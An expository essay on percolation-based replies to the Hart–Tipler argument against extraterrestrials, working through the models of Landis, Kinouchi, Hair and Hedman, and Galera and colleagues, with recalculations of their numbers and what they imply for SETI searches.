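# Invasion percolation as a reply to the Hart–Tipler argument against extraterrestrials

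## The argument from absence and the first percolation replies, 1975 to 2013

The Milky Way has roughly a hundred billion stars and is about ten billion years old. That seems to leave plenty of room and time for technological civilizations, yet nobody has found a trace of one. Astronomers call this the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. One resolution is the Hart–Tipler argument, named after Michael Hart and Frank Tipler. It holds that a civilization able to spread between stars would have reached Earth long ago, and since none has, no such civilization exists in the Galaxy.

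One family of replies uses mathematics from the physics of porous materials to dispute a single step of that reasoning. *Invasion percolation solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects* (Galera, Galanti and Kinouchi, 2018) describes a civilization that spans the Galaxy but grows slowly and leaves large regions empty, so Earth could lie in one of the gaps. (SETI is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence through radio signals, laser signals or other signs of technology.) The model is based on simpler ones that were developed in reply to Hart.

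### Ships in 1975, probes in 1980

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, starts from a claim he calls Fact A: "There are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now." He then tries to rule out every explanation except that no such beings exist. He calculates that a ship with a nuclear engine could reach a tenth of light speed, and stop again, on about nine times its own weight in fuel, so travel is feasible. He argues that lack of interest also fails as an explanation, because cultures change, and a preference such as contemplation over exploring would have to hold for every species in the Galaxy at every stage of its history.

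The remaining explanation is that extraterrestrials have not had time to reach Earth. Hart imagines expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light years, with each colony later sending out its own expeditions. Without pauses between voyages, the colonized region is a sphere whose radius grows at a tenth of light speed, and it covers most of the Galaxy within 650,000 years. Pauses about as long as the voyages roughly double that time. Either way, a civilization whose ships are still on their way to Earth must have started within the last two million years or so, which is one part in 5,000 of the Galaxy's age. Hart thinks such recent timing would be too great a coincidence to believe.

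With Tipler's machines included, the argument has this form:

1. Interstellar travel at a modest fraction of light speed is feasible.
2. At such speeds an expanding civilization can cross the Galaxy in far less time than the Galaxy has existed.
3. Expansion fills space evenly, so the frontier leaves no suitable star, the Sun included, unvisited for long.
4. Neither extraterrestrials nor their machines are here.
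5. Therefore no expanding civilization exists in the Galaxy, unless one set out very recently.

Hart argues that any large population of civilizations would include at least one that expands. He concludes that humans are probably the first civilization in the Galaxy and that an extensive search for radio messages is probably a waste of money.

Percolation is an objection to premise 3, which Hart states in a parenthesis: "There is no real chance of the Sun being accidentally overlooked." He explains that if the residents of one nearby system ignored the Sun, an expedition from one of their colonies or from another neighbour would arrive within a few thousand years. This is persuasive as long as the Sun has settled neighbours. But if unvisited stars are clustered, the stars around an unvisited star are probably empty too, and nobody is close by to make another attempt.

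Hart's paper doesn't include self-replicating probes, though popular summaries sometimes credit him with the idea. These are machines that travel to another star and build copies of themselves from local material. Hart's colonizers travel in person, either in suspended animation or on ships where generations live and die. Robots appear once, as a possible crew for a cargo of frozen zygotes. Tipler brought the probes into the argument in 1980, and Tipler (1981), *Extraterrestrial intelligent beings do not exist*, presented the case to readers of *Physics Today*. Ornstein (1982), a biologist replying to him in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, notes that Tipler replaced Hart's humanoid colonizers with machines to avoid the cost of supporting fragile passengers. Tipler didn't invent the machines. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits Robert Freitas with the first quantitative engineering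 analysis of such a probe, in 1979–1980, and treats Tipler as a later promoter.

Tipler's timetable is slower than Hart's. Universe Today's *Why would an alien civilization send out Von Neumann probes* gives his figure as about 300 million years to explore the Galaxy, which is still a few percent of its age. His version also makes premise 3 harder to attack, because there are fewer reasons for a machine to skip a star if it can get what it needs from asteroids. In *Intelligent Life in Cosmology* (2007), Tipler still rests the case on premise 4, which he calls an "undeniable fact".

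### Percolation on a small lattice

Percolation theory began as a way to study how liquid finds its way through a porous solid. In its simplest form it needs only a grid and a coin. Take a square lattice and toss a biased coin for each site, so that the site is open with probability p and closed otherwise. Two open sites belong to the same cluster if a walker can get from one to the other through open sites only, moving up, down, left or right and never diagonally. Here is a lattice of 36 sites, 23 of them open (#) and 13 closed (.):

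```
# # . # # .
. # # # . #
# # . . # #
# . # . . #
# # . # # #
. # # # . .
```

Twenty-two of the open sites form one cluster, which touches all four edges. The remaining open site, third from the left in the fourth row, has closed sites on all four sides. Liquid poured in at the top would reach the bottom but never wet that site. The site and the six closed sites around it form a seven-site void inside the cluster.

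Whether a cluster crosses a grid this small is partly luck. On a very large lattice, luck averages out and the fraction of open sites has a sharp threshold, about 0.593 for the square lattice. Every cluster is finite below the threshold, and one cluster runs across the whole lattice above it. A cubic lattice, where each site has six neighbours, has a much lower threshold, which *Bond and Site Percolation in Three Dimensions* (2013) puts at 0.3116.

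A rough calculation shows why there is a threshold. A walker who has just entered a site of the cubic lattice has five other neighbours to try, of which 5p are open on average. If 5p is less than one, the paths die out, so the threshold is at least 0.2. The true value is higher because paths run into each other, so some open neighbours are already in the cluster.

Just above the threshold, voids remain because a cluster can span the lattice without containing most of it. On a cubic lattice with p at 0.32, 68 percent of the sites are closed, and the spanning cluster is thin and branching, with large holes. As p rises, isolated pieces join the main cluster and the holes shrink. Large voids therefore occur in a narrow range of p, and anyone who relies on them to answer Hart has to explain why the Galaxy should be in that range.

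### Colonies that stay at home

Geoffrey Landis, then at NASA's Lewis Research Center, was the first to turn this into an answer to Hart. He presented his model at a symposium in 1993 and published it five years later in *The Fermi Paradox* (Landis 1998). The symposium proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), contain the full reasoning. Landis accepts Hart's objection that an explanation based on motives must hold for every civilization, and he answers it by letting motives vary from one civilization to another.

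He assumes that ships have a maximum range, so each system has only a small number N of suitable stars within reach. He also assumes that each colony develops its own culture, because centuries pass before it can build starships. With probability P, that culture colonizes, settling every suitable star in range except those already inhabited. Otherwise, it never sends a ship.

On the small lattice above, # marks a system whose people would colonize once they arrived, and . marks one whose people would stay at home. Colonizers starting anywhere in the large cluster settle all 22 of its sites and every closed site next to one, which here means all 13. The void shrinks from seven sites to one, which stays empty for good because none of its four inhabited neighbours sends ships. On Landis's account, Earth could be in that position.

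His own simulation used a cubic lattice, with N = 6 and P = 1/3. The outcome depends on where P falls:

- Below the threshold, colonization always stops after a finite number of colonies, with stay-at-home worlds all round the outside. Earth is unvisited because nobody got far.
- Near the threshold, settled regions and empty regions both come in all sizes, and Earth may lie in a very large empty one.
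- Above the threshold, colonization continues without limit and Earth has to be in one of the small voids left behind.

A site certainly stays empty if all N of its neighbours are of the stay-at-home kind, which happens with probability (1 − P)^N. (The NASA proceedings have P^N here, apparently a slip.) For six neighbours and P = 1/3, the probability is 8.8 percent, so at least one star in eleven or twelve stays empty. It falls to 1.6 percent at P = 0.5 and to less than a tenth of a percent at P = 0.7. Larger voids add something to each figure, but the share of empty sites still falls steeply as P rises.

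So the reply is strong if P is close to 0.31 and weak if it is much higher. Landis has little evidence that P is close to 0.31. He takes N to be about 5 because a 1969 star catalogue lists five single, roughly Sun-like stars within 30 light years. He takes P to be 1/3 because humanity seems about equally likely to destroy itself, to survive without expanding, or to reach the stars, and he admits there is no reliable way to estimate it. He finds it interesting that the two guesses fall near the threshold, but nothing in the model requires them to.

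The choice of six neighbours has held up better. *Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (Cartin, 2018) replaced the lattice with the actual positions of known stars within 40 parsecs (130 light years). Systems have six neighbours on average if ships can travel about 3 parsecs, or about 5 parsecs if only the brighter single stars are counted.

The more serious problem is the assumption that stay-at-home colonies never become colonizers. Cartin relays Wiley's objection that the voids disappear if these colonies start colonizing after a while, or if colonies die out and neighbours resettle their stars. Hart made the same point about the contemplative Vegans. Landis answers that a civilization which has gone millions of years without colonizing has probably become stable and has no drive to start, but this takes for granted the millions of years without colonizing that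 need explaining. Landis grants that Tipler's probes would have no range limit, which removes his own first assumption, and replies with a separate argument about the cost of building them.

### The tribe that nobody has visited

In 2001 the Brazilian physicist Osame Kinouchi made a different argument against premise 3 in *Persistence solves Fermi Paradox but challenges SETI projects*. Kinouchi compares us to an Amazonian people whom outsiders have never contacted. Aircraft fly at 1,000 kilometres an hour, so a global civilization has had ample time to reach them, but they would be wrong to conclude that none exists. Photographs of the Earth at night show settlement in bright clumps with wide dark areas between them, and Kinouchi expects the same of a settled galaxy.

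The analogy works well against the bare inference that extraterrestrials had time to come and so would have come, but less well as a model of how a population could be missed by accident. Kinouchi cites a Brazilian government estimate of two hundred uncontacted populations in Amazonia, and remarks that satellites could find them but few people would bother to make contact. That explains their isolation by motive, a kind of explanation he says he doesn't need.

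For the mathematics he turns to "persistence", a phenomenon that physicists study in diffusing systems. The probability that a site is still unvisited at time t can, in some of these systems, take the form

P(t) = P∞ + Ct^(−θ)

Here P∞ is the share of sites that are never visited. The constant C sets the size of the part that shrinks with time, and the persistence exponent θ determines how fast it shrinks. In Hart's expanding sphere, P∞ is zero and the other term vanishes once the frontier has passed. In Kinouchi's formula, P∞ can be above zero, and the other term falls slowly, as a power of time. With θ = 1/2, the elapsed time must grow by a factor of a hundred to cut that term to a tenth; with θ = 0.1, it must grow by a factor of ten billion.

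All of this depends on values that Kinouchi doesn't supply. For the formula, he cites a study of particles that react and diffuse along a line, and he doesn't derive P∞ or θ for colonists in three dimensions. He also argues that, because contact with a more advanced civilization usually destroys the weaker one, a people still independent enough to puzzle over the Fermi paradox must live in an unvisited place, however unusual such places are. If so, the reply holds even when voids are rare. This kind of reasoning from one's own existence is hard to judge, since a nearly full galaxy would also contain very few independent peoples to consider the paradox. Kinouchi also infers that unvisited stars cluster together, and uses this to suggest where SETI should look.

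To test the idea he proposed a branching model. Scatter N points on a sheet, each either empty or home to a civilization. In each step a civilization dies out with probability q, founds a new colony with probability p, or carries on unchanged with probability 1 − p − q. (New civilizations also arise from nothing, but so seldom that he sets their rate to zero.) One civilization therefore leaves on average

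σ = (1 − p − q) + 2p = 1 + p − q

civilizations after one step. If q is larger than p, σ is below one and colonization fizzles out. If p is larger, the process is supercritical: colonies on average more than replace themselves, so that it can spread without limit. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.2 the ratio is 1.1, and a single civilization becomes about 14,000 in a hundred steps.

Real colonists need free stars nearby, so the exponential growth is only a first approximation, as Kinouchi says. He expected crowding to leave large regions empty for long periods, and promised simulations in two and three dimensions. His stated rules make such long-lasting gaps doubtful. A living colony beside an empty point gets another chance to settle it at every step, and the rules include nothing like Landis's permanently non-colonizing settlements, which could block access to it. In 2018 Galera and colleagues illustrated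 colonization with large voids and long delays using a different process, a generalized form of invasion percolation.

### What repeated attempts do to a void

Meanwhile, Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman, of Florida Gulf Coast University, had simulated colonization in *Spatial dispersion of interstellar civilizations* (2012; journal issue January 2013). They used a cubic lattice like Landis's with two changes. Colonists can also move diagonally, so a site has up to 26 neighbours instead of six. And each settled site gets a new chance to colonize another at every step, so it may settle all, some or none of its neighbours, and may succeed after an earlier failure.

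The second change matters most. If a colony has a 1 percent chance per step of settling a particular empty neighbour, that neighbour is still empty after 250 steps with probability 0.99^250, or about 8 percent. With six settled neighbours trying independently, the probability drops to about three in ten million. Under Landis's rule, by contrast, a site surrounded by six colonies that never expand stays empty no matter how many steps pass.

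Hair and Hedman ran 250 steps of 1,000 years each, with ships limited to 1 percent of light speed. Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) summarizes the results. The civilization most inclined to emigrate spread about 500 light years in 250,000 years, or 0.2 percent of light speed. At that pace it would cross the Galaxy in some 50 million years, which is far slower than Hart's estimate but still quick compared with the Galaxy's age. Voids formed in the interior, but most of the large ones later filled. Across several runs with a wide range of settings, the largest interior void was roughly 30 light years in diameter. A void that size would occupy about one part in 37,000 of the volume of a settled sphere 500 light years in radius.

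They concluded that Landis's explanation fails. Their argument is good against his particular voids because it shows that the voids stay open only if the refusal to colonize lasts forever, which neither Hart nor Wiley would grant. It is weaker against the general idea that colonization may be patchy. Cartin regards the matter as open. He points to a two-dimensional simulation by Vukotić and Ćirković in which civilizations mostly spread over regions of about 100 parsecs and seldom more, which would leave gaps of the kind Landis wanted.

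Hair and Hedman also argue that Earth could not have gone unnoticed in a void 30 light years wide, since humans have broadcast by radio since the early twentieth century. A signal from the centre of such a void reaches the edge in 15 years, but somebody there has to be listening for a faint and unfamiliar transmission. A ship sent in response at the model's top speed would then need another 1,500 years to arrive.

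## The invasion percolation model of 2018 and its numbers

In Hair and Hedman's simulation, repeated attempts at settlement soon filled most of the voids. Galera and colleagues also allow repeated attempts, but they make some stars much harder to settle than others, so colonies next to a hard one can fail to settle it for millions of years. They adapted the idea from invasion percolation, which the physicists Wilkinson and Willemsen introduced in 1983 to describe one fluid pushing another out of a porous solid.

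### Always the easiest site

In place of a coin toss, invasion percolation gives each site a barrier E, a fixed random number from 0 to 1. The cluster grows from a seed by a single rule: of all the empty sites touching the cluster, take the one with the lowest barrier. Here is a small lattice with the seed S in the middle:

```
.82  .35  .71  .15  .64
.27  .60  .91  .44  .77
.69  .20   S   .86  .09
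.53  .95  .73  .38  .66
.48  .22  .80  .56  .31
```

The seed's neighbours have barriers of 0.91, 0.20, 0.86 and 0.73, so the cluster first grows left, to the 0.20 site. Of the sites it now touches, the one above the 0.20 site has the lowest barrier, 0.60. Filling that site gives the cluster access to sites with barriers of 0.27 and 0.35, which it fills next. The site at the right-hand edge has the lowest barrier of all, 0.09, but it stays empty for now because sites with higher barriers surround it.

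On a large lattice the cluster develops holes of all sizes. According to *Directed percolation and directed animals* (2017), it looks like an ordinary percolation cluster at the threshold, even though nobody sets p to that value. This is because the sites with barriers up to just above the threshold form an infinite connected cluster. Once the invasion enters that cluster, it always touches at least one of these sites, so it never takes a harder one again. The remaining harder sites stay empty, along with any easy sites they enclose.

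The rule determines the order of the moves but not when they happen. Physicists usually measure time in this model by counting the sites invaded so far, so the move to 0.60 takes one unit, just like the move to 0.20. This measure can't be used to answer Hart's argument, which depends on how many years colonization takes.

### Attempts every thousand years

Galera and colleagues add a clock by letting colonists try every site they touch, with odds that depend on the barrier:

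1. Divide a flat region 1,000 light years on a side into a lattice of 100 × 100 cells, each 10 light years wide, and give each cell a random barrier E.
2. Put one colony in the central cell.
3. At every time step Δt, set at 1,000 years, the colonies attempt to settle the empty cells directly above, below, left and right of them.
4. An attempt on a cell with barrier E succeeds with probability exp(−βE). The difficulty β is the same everywhere and is the model's one free parameter. (One web version of the paper drops the minus sign, which would give probabilities above one.)
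5. A settled cell stays settled and makes attempts of its own.

If β is zero, every attempt succeeds and the frontier advances 10 light years per thousand years, or 1 percent of light speed. This was also the top speed in Hair and Hedman's simulation.

Larger values of β slow the frontier very unevenly. One colony has probability exp(−βE) per step of settling a cell with barrier E, so it needs exp(βE) steps on average. At β = 5, a cell with E = 0.2 takes about 3 steps and a cell with E = 0.6 about 20. At β = 25, the same cells take about 148 steps and 3.3 million steps, and in the small lattice above, the move to the cell with barrier 0.60 would account for more than 99 percent of the time spent on the first four moves.

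When β is large, the easiest available cell is therefore nearly always colonized first, and colonization follows almost the same order as invasion percolation. When β is small, the barriers hardly matter. Gabrielli, Caldarelli and Pietronero studied nearly the same growth rule about twenty years earlier in *Invasion Percolation with Temperature and the Nature of SOC in Real Systems*, though Galera and colleagues don't cite it. In the earlier model, exactly one bond (a link between sites) joins the cluster at each step, with a probability proportional to exp(−βx), where x corresponds to E. An infinite β gives invasion percolation. A β of 0 makes every bond on the boundary equally likely to be next, which gives the Eden model, a standard model of compact growth with a rough edge.

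### Voids in the simulated patch

The simulations are consistent with these two limits. At low β the colonies form a compact cluster, and above β ≈ 15 large voids appear in it. The void sizes roughly follow a power law in which the probability that a void has more than S cells is proportional to 1/S, so voids of over 100 cells are a tenth as common as voids of over 10. Larger voids are rarer but contain more cells, so the voids of 100 to 1,000 cells together cover about as much area as those of 10 to 100. A random unvisited star is therefore quite likely to be in a large void.

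Galera and colleagues use this to answer Hair and Hedman, arguing that the earlier simulation lost its voids because its probability of success was constant. The reply is sound, because at β = 25 a cell with E = 0.6 has a 99.97 percent probability of staying empty for 250 steps, the length of Hair and Hedman's runs, even if it has the maximum of four neighbours and all of them try independently at every step. The barrier belongs to the cell, so every colony that tries to settle it faces the same poor odds. Voids can therefore last even though every colony keeps trying to expand, while Landis's model needed colonies that permanently refuse to expand.

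This requires an extreme assumption about how hard colonization is. At β = 25, a colony needs an average of 270 million years of attempts to settle a neighbouring cell of middling difficulty (E = 0.5). Galera and colleagues don't derive β from anything known about planets or starships, and it isn't obvious why people who have already settled one star would need so long to settle the next.

They also report that the time needed to colonize a given share of the lattice grows as exp(αβ), with α a constant. Colonists can go around a very hard cell, but on a square lattice the cells with barriers below 0.593 are only just enough to make a connected route. Any long journey must therefore include some cells with barriers near that value. Each of these takes about exp(0.593β) steps, and these waits make up most of the total time, so the total grows exponentially with β.

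The averages come from only ten runs, which is few for a process like this. Villarrubia, Álvarez Domenech and colleagues (2019), in *First-Passage Percolation under extreme disorder*, simulated a closely related model in which each link of a lattice has a random crossing time and each site is reached by the fastest route. When the crossing times varied extremely widely, the mean over 1,000 runs differed from the mean over 10,000, because the slowest run dominated each average. The waits at β = 25 vary less, but one unlucky start can still distort the average. In about one run in 120, all four cells around the seed have barriers above 0.7, and the colonists then usually need more than ten million steps to leave the seed.

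### From the patch to the Galaxy

To apply the model to the whole Galaxy, Galera and colleagues start from their fitted time for β = 25 and a density of 0.1 (colonies holding a tenth of the cells), which they take to be about ten million years. They multiply this by 2,800, the ratio of the area of the Galaxy's habitable zone (the part thought suitable for complex life) to the area of the patch. The result is roughly 10^10 years, about the age of the Galaxy, so colonization could still be under way.

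The checks from here on are new calculations from the model's rules and are not in the paper. At β = 25, the fitted formula gives about 1.1 × 10^7 time steps of 1,000 years each, so colonizing just a tenth of the small patch would take about 10^10 years. The rules confirm that the formula counts steps, not years. Ten million years is 10,000 steps, and a colony needs more than 10,000 steps on average to settle any cell with a barrier above 0.37. Cells with lower barriers are too few to form large clusters on a square lattice, so after ten million years the colonists would still be confined to a small group of cells around the seed.

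Multiplying by area is also a mistake, but it makes the estimate too long. It would be right if one crew settled all the cells in turn, but colonies spread in parallel, so the time depends on how far the frontier has to travel. Mathematicians have proved that in the crossing-time model the region reached expands at a steady speed on a large enough scale, as Villarrubia and colleagues explain. The edge of the patch is 500 light years from the seed. A journey of 70,000 light years, most of the way across the Galaxy's disc, is 140 times as far. Using 140 instead of 2,800 makes the estimate 20 times shorter, while correcting the units makes it 1,000 times longer. The result is about 1.5 × 10^12 years, more than a hundred times the age of the Galaxy.

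At β = 25, a flat Galaxy would therefore be almost entirely uncolonized. The answer to Hart's question would then be the old one, that nobody has had time to get here, and it would not depend on the voids.

### How far β can vary

Galera and colleagues say that their model needs no fine tuning, unlike Landis's, in which the share of colonizing cultures has to lie near the percolation threshold. This is true of pure invasion percolation, where the cluster ends up at the threshold whatever the starting conditions, but not at a finite β. Gabrielli and colleagues found that the cluster then has fractal holes only up to a certain size, which grows roughly in proportion to β, and is compact on larger scales. They concluded that the cluster becomes fractal at all scales only if 1/β is tuned to zero.

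*Unified theory for the scaling of the crossover between strong and weak* (Villarrubia-Moreno and Córdoba-Torres, 2024) derives a formula for the corresponding length in the crossing-time model, and one of its cases has the same distribution of waits as the colonization model. For a square lattice at β = 25, the formula gives a length of 36 to 56 cells, or roughly 360 to 560 light years. Voids dominate the pictures because the patch is only two or three times as wide as that. A simulation a hundred times wider would contain many more voids, but of about the same size.

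In pure invasion percolation a larger β is always better for voids. Once there is a clock, a larger β also slows colonization, and there are only about 10^10 years available. After a time t, colonists have filled most of the cells they touch that have barriers below about

ln(t/Δt)/β

since a cell with exactly that barrier takes t on average. For 10^10 years, t/Δt is ten million and its logarithm is 16.1. The table shows what this means for different values of β.

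| β | Average wait at a cell with E = 0.5 | Barriers overcome after 10^10 years | State of a square lattice around the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.8 million years | all | full |
| 20 | 22 million years | up to 0.81 | connected, with small voids |
| 25 | 270 million years | up to 0.64 | connected, with large voids |
| 30 | 3.3 billion years | up to 0.54 | a limited cluster, still below the threshold |

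A connected cluster has large voids only if the third column is a little above 0.593, which restricts β to the low and middle twenties. The time step also matters. At β = 25, colonists who tried every 100 years would have overcome barriers up to 0.74 and closed most of the large voids. If they tried every 10,000 years, they would have overcome barriers only up to 0.55, too low for a connected cluster. So the model does need tuning, but of β instead of Landis's P.

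The time needed to cross the Galaxy narrows the choice further. Large voids last only while the barriers overcome are close to the threshold, when colonists have had time for roughly one of the long waits that every route includes. Crossing the Galaxy takes a great many of those waits in succession. To bring the crossing time down from 1.5 × 10^12 years to 10^10, β has to fall to about 17. By the end of such a crossing, colonists in the oldest territory would have overcome barriers up to 0.95, leaving only about 5 percent of cells there empty. Large voids would survive only where the frontier had passed within the last 150 million years or so, a band roughly 1,000 light years deep, which is also the width of the simulated patch. The simulation is therefore a fair picture of the region just behind the frontier, but most of a colonized Galaxy would be much fuller.

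### The third dimension

The Galaxy's disc is thin compared with its width, but it is still about 1,000 light years thick, or a hundred of the model's cells. Colonists can go over or under an obstacle as well as around it, which lowers the relevant threshold from 0.593 to 0.312. The waiting time depends exponentially on the barrier, so this change shortens it greatly. Averaged over the cells below the threshold, the wait at β = 25 is about 180,000 steps on a square lattice and about 310 on a cubic one.

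If the crossing time falls in the same proportion, colonists with β = 25 cross the Galaxy in two or three billion years. The claim that a slow civilization could have spanned the Galaxy by now would then hold, although for a reason that Galera and colleagues don't give. But the model still wouldn't produce large regions without colonies. After 10^10 years the colonists near the starting point have overcome barriers up to 0.64, more than twice the cubic threshold. About 36 percent of cells are still empty, but only about one empty cell in 500 has no settled neighbour. The usual definition of a void as a set of connected empty cells is misleading here, because 36 percent is enough for the empty cells on a cubic lattice to link up across the whole volume. They count as one enormous void even though almost every part of it is next to a colony.

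A cubic lattice would have broad empty regions after 10^10 years only if the barriers the colonists overcame were near 0.312, which requires β ≈ 50. Each of the unavoidable long waits would then last about 10^10 years, and the colonists would hardly have left their own neighbourhood.

In three dimensions, the model therefore explains the absence of visitors differently than intended. Earth could well be unvisited because the Sun is a hard target, as more than a third of all stars would be at β = 25, but distance from the colonists is an unlikely reason. This is a weaker reply to Hart because it requires a reason why colonists at a neighbouring star would keep failing to colonise the solar system for billions of years.

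### The simplifications the authors concede

Galera and colleagues acknowledge that in their model β stays fixed, colonies never die, colonists reach only adjacent cells, and the voids slowly fill. Many of the voids depend on the restriction to adjacent cells. In the small lattice above, a ship able to travel two cells would go straight from the seed to the cell marked 0.09. Even allowing diagonal moves lowers the percolation threshold on a square lattice from 0.593 to 0.407.

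Allowing colonies in the model to die would probably strengthen the paper's case a little. Neighbours would soon resettle an easy cell, but a hard one that had taken a billion years to settle would probably stay empty for a very long time after its colony failed.

The fixed β is the least plausible of the four, because it means colonists learn nothing useful in billions of years. If experience or better technology, such as self-replicating machines, lowered β from 25 to 12, a neighbouring colony would take about 160 million years on average to settle the hardest cell in the model, and every void near a settled region would be filled within a small fraction of the Galaxy's age.

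## What the model implies for SETI and whether the inference holds

Galera and colleagues turn the voids into practical advice about where to look for extraterrestrials. Their reasoning goes as follows:

1. No colonizers have reached Earth.
2. Colonizers near Earth would have arrived by now, so there are none nearby. The authors call this the Proximal Fermi Paradox.
3. Earth therefore lies in an empty region of radius R, which they guess is about 1,000 light years.
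4. Searches of nearby stars are therefore unlikely to find colonizers.

Kinouchi had given much the same advice in 2001. He thought the Fermi paradox was valid on small scales but not on large ones, and he called the study of neighbouring stars a waste of time and money. He wanted astronomers to look for radio, laser or neutrino signals from distant stars, and for artificial features in star clusters and nearby galaxies. He admitted that this would be hard, because astronomers could find natural explanations for any odd-looking galaxy, just as the uncontacted Amazonians in his analogy can see satellites in the night sky but would take them for something natural.

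Galera and colleagues also predict that astronomers will find no signs of life on old planets near the Sun, and they name Proxima b, TRAPPIST-1, Tau Ceti and Ross 128, all within about 40 light years. The voids alone don't imply this, because a planet can have life without anyone on it building starships. The prediction also assumes that old biospheres usually produce colonizers. The only known biosphere consisted of microbes for most of its history and has yet to produce an interstellar colonizer. Finding bacteria on Proxima b would be evidence against this assumption, but not against the existence of the voids.

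The argument also leaves out civilizations that don't colonize. One that arose 50 light years away and never launched a ship would not have visited Earth, but a radio telescope could still detect its transmissions. Wright (2021), in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, points out that the Fermi paradox assumes that technological life spreads through the Galaxy, while the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations by multiplying factors such as the share of planets with life, assumes that it stays put. If it does stay put, a search of nearby stars can succeed even if the Proximal Fermi Paradox is correct.

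### Would the neighbours have come?

The Proximal Fermi Paradox doesn't follow from the model. Suppose the Sun's cell has a random barrier and a single colony has occupied the next cell, ten light years away, for a billion years. At β = 25, the model's success rule gives the Sun a 42 percent chance of still being unsettled. After ten billion years, the chance is still 33 percent. The absence of visitors therefore makes a colony in the next cell two or three times less likely, but is far from ruling one out.

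Assuming that visiting is easier than settling does not repair the argument. Neighbours who found the solar system too hard to colonize could still have sent a probe past it, but so could colonists at the edge of a void, since a probe travelling at 1 percent of light speed crosses 1,000 light years in 100,000 years. The voids therefore don't explain why nobody has visited if hard sites deter only settlers, and if hard sites deter visitors too, there could be a colony nearby that has never sent a probe here.

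The figure for R has even less support. A void with a radius of 1,000 light years would cover about 31,000 of the model's cells, three times as many as the simulated patch contains. At β = 25, even a larger simulation would not produce a void of that size.

The simulations suggest a much smaller R, because a random unvisited star is about as likely to be in a small void as in a large one. If the largest voids have 1,000 cells, about 30 percent of unvisited stars are in voids of fewer than 10 cells, 35 percent in voids of 10 to 99, and 35 percent in larger ones. A round void of 1,000 cells has a radius of about 180 light years, and a random star inside it is on average 60 light years from the edge. For a void of 100 cells, the average is 19 light years. Real voids are ragged, so these distances are even shorter in practice.

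If Earth is in one of these voids, the nearest colonists are probably a few tens of light years away, among the stars that SETI surveys usually examine first. They would be closer in three dimensions, because almost every empty cell then touches a colony. This implies the opposite of what Galera and colleagues advise.

### What our independence shows

Kinouchi gives another argument that Earth is in a void, based on the idea that an independent people must live in an unvisited place. But he assumes a galactic civilization, so the argument can't be evidence that there is one. It also gives no reason to think we are in a large void rather than a single hard cell surrounded by colonies, where we would be just as independent.

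To see what being unvisited does tell us, compare two hypotheses that seem equally likely beforehand. On one, the Galaxy is colonized but 40 percent of sites remain unvisited, which is roughly the share on a square lattice at β = 25 after ten billion years. On the other, the Galaxy is empty apart from us. We would be unvisited with probability 0.4 on the first hypothesis and 1 on the second, so the probability of a colonized Galaxy falls from 50 percent to

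0.4 / (0.4 + 1) ≈ 29 percent.

If colonists had missed only 0.1 percent of sites, the probability that the Galaxy is colonized would fall to about 0.1 percent. Percolation therefore substantially weakens Hart's argument, because the absence of visitors then modestly lowers the probability of a colonized Galaxy instead of nearly ruling it out. Percolation can't make that absence evidence for colonists.

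If we keep the odds even because only unvisited peoples are around to do this calculation, we must do so whether 40 percent of the Galaxy's sites are unvisited or only 0.1 percent. Nobody would then need percolation to answer Hart.

The even odds were only for illustration, but there are good reasons to take an empty Galaxy seriously. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, show that using a single best guess for each uncertain factor can hide this possibility. In their toy example, the chance of intelligent life at a star is the product of nine unknown factors, each between 0 and 0.2. Setting every factor to the midpoint, 0.1, gives one chance in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilizations on average, and an empty one would be practically impossible. But if each factor is drawn at random from its range, the Galaxy is empty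 21 percent of the time, because the product is sometimes extremely small.

They then did the same with the Drake equation. Drawing factors from published estimates gave a 30 percent probability that we are alone in the Galaxy. Their own ranges, which allow for enormous uncertainty about how often life begins, gave 52 percent, even though the average number of civilizations was 27 million. (A few very crowded possibilities account for the high average.)

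Finding no one among 1,000 nearby stars raised the 52 percent probability of an empty Galaxy to 53 percent, and the absence of any civilization within 18 parsecs (59 light years) raised it to 57 percent. The fact that nobody has settled here raised it to 99.6 percent. That last figure depends on settlers spreading everywhere in time, whereas percolation can leave some sites unvisited. If we suppose instead that every Galaxy with other civilizations is a colonized one with 40 percent of its sites unvisited, the same fact raises the probability from 52 percent to only about 73 percent.

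### What radio searches have found

The largest search so far is Breakthrough Listen, a $100 million programme that began in 2015. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) describes surveys of 692 and then 1,327 nearby stars. The best-known candidate signal came from observations of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, and was the first to pass all the programme's filters. The team later found signals of similar shape when the telescope was pointing elsewhere, and concluded that the candidate came from human technology.

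*A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (Croft 2026) covers far more stars. Most radio searches look for signals within a very narrow range of frequencies, which no known natural source produces, but transmitters on Earth increasingly spread their power over a wide range. Croft therefore looked for any excess radio emission between 2 and 4 gigahertz from stars within 100 parsecs (326 light years). He found 51 convincing matches between a star and a radio source. Fifty of the stars were known natural emitters, and the remaining radio source turned out not to be at the position of its matched star.

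From this he calculates that fewer than 1.5 in 10,000 of the apparently single, roughly Sun-like stars he could test have a steady transmitter above 10^9 watts per hertz. Croft cites an estimate that all of Earth's radio leakage amounts to about 400 watts per hertz, and that a civilization that controlled its planet's whole energy supply would leak about 400,000. His limit is 2,500 times the larger of these figures, so he would not have detected present-day Earth's leakage even if every one of these stars had a copy of Earth.

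These results are consistent with a void around Earth, but also with an empty Galaxy or a neighbourhood full of quiet colonies, so they can't favour the percolation model over those alternatives.

More distant stars provide a better test, because a colonized Galaxy should have colonies there. A telescope pointed at a nearby star also collects signals from everything behind it. In *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch*, Mason, Garrett and Siemion (2025) used a model of the Milky Way to estimate that Breakthrough Listen's surveys covered about 6.2 million of these background stars in 1,229 pointings. They conclude that at most one stellar system in 100,000 within 2,500 parsecs (about 8,000 light years) has a transmitter that is nearly always on and is as bright from Earth as a source sending 5 × 10^16 watts in all directions. That power is 5,000 times the equivalent figure for the former Arecibo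 radio telescope. The limit applies only to narrowband signals at the frequencies the surveys covered.

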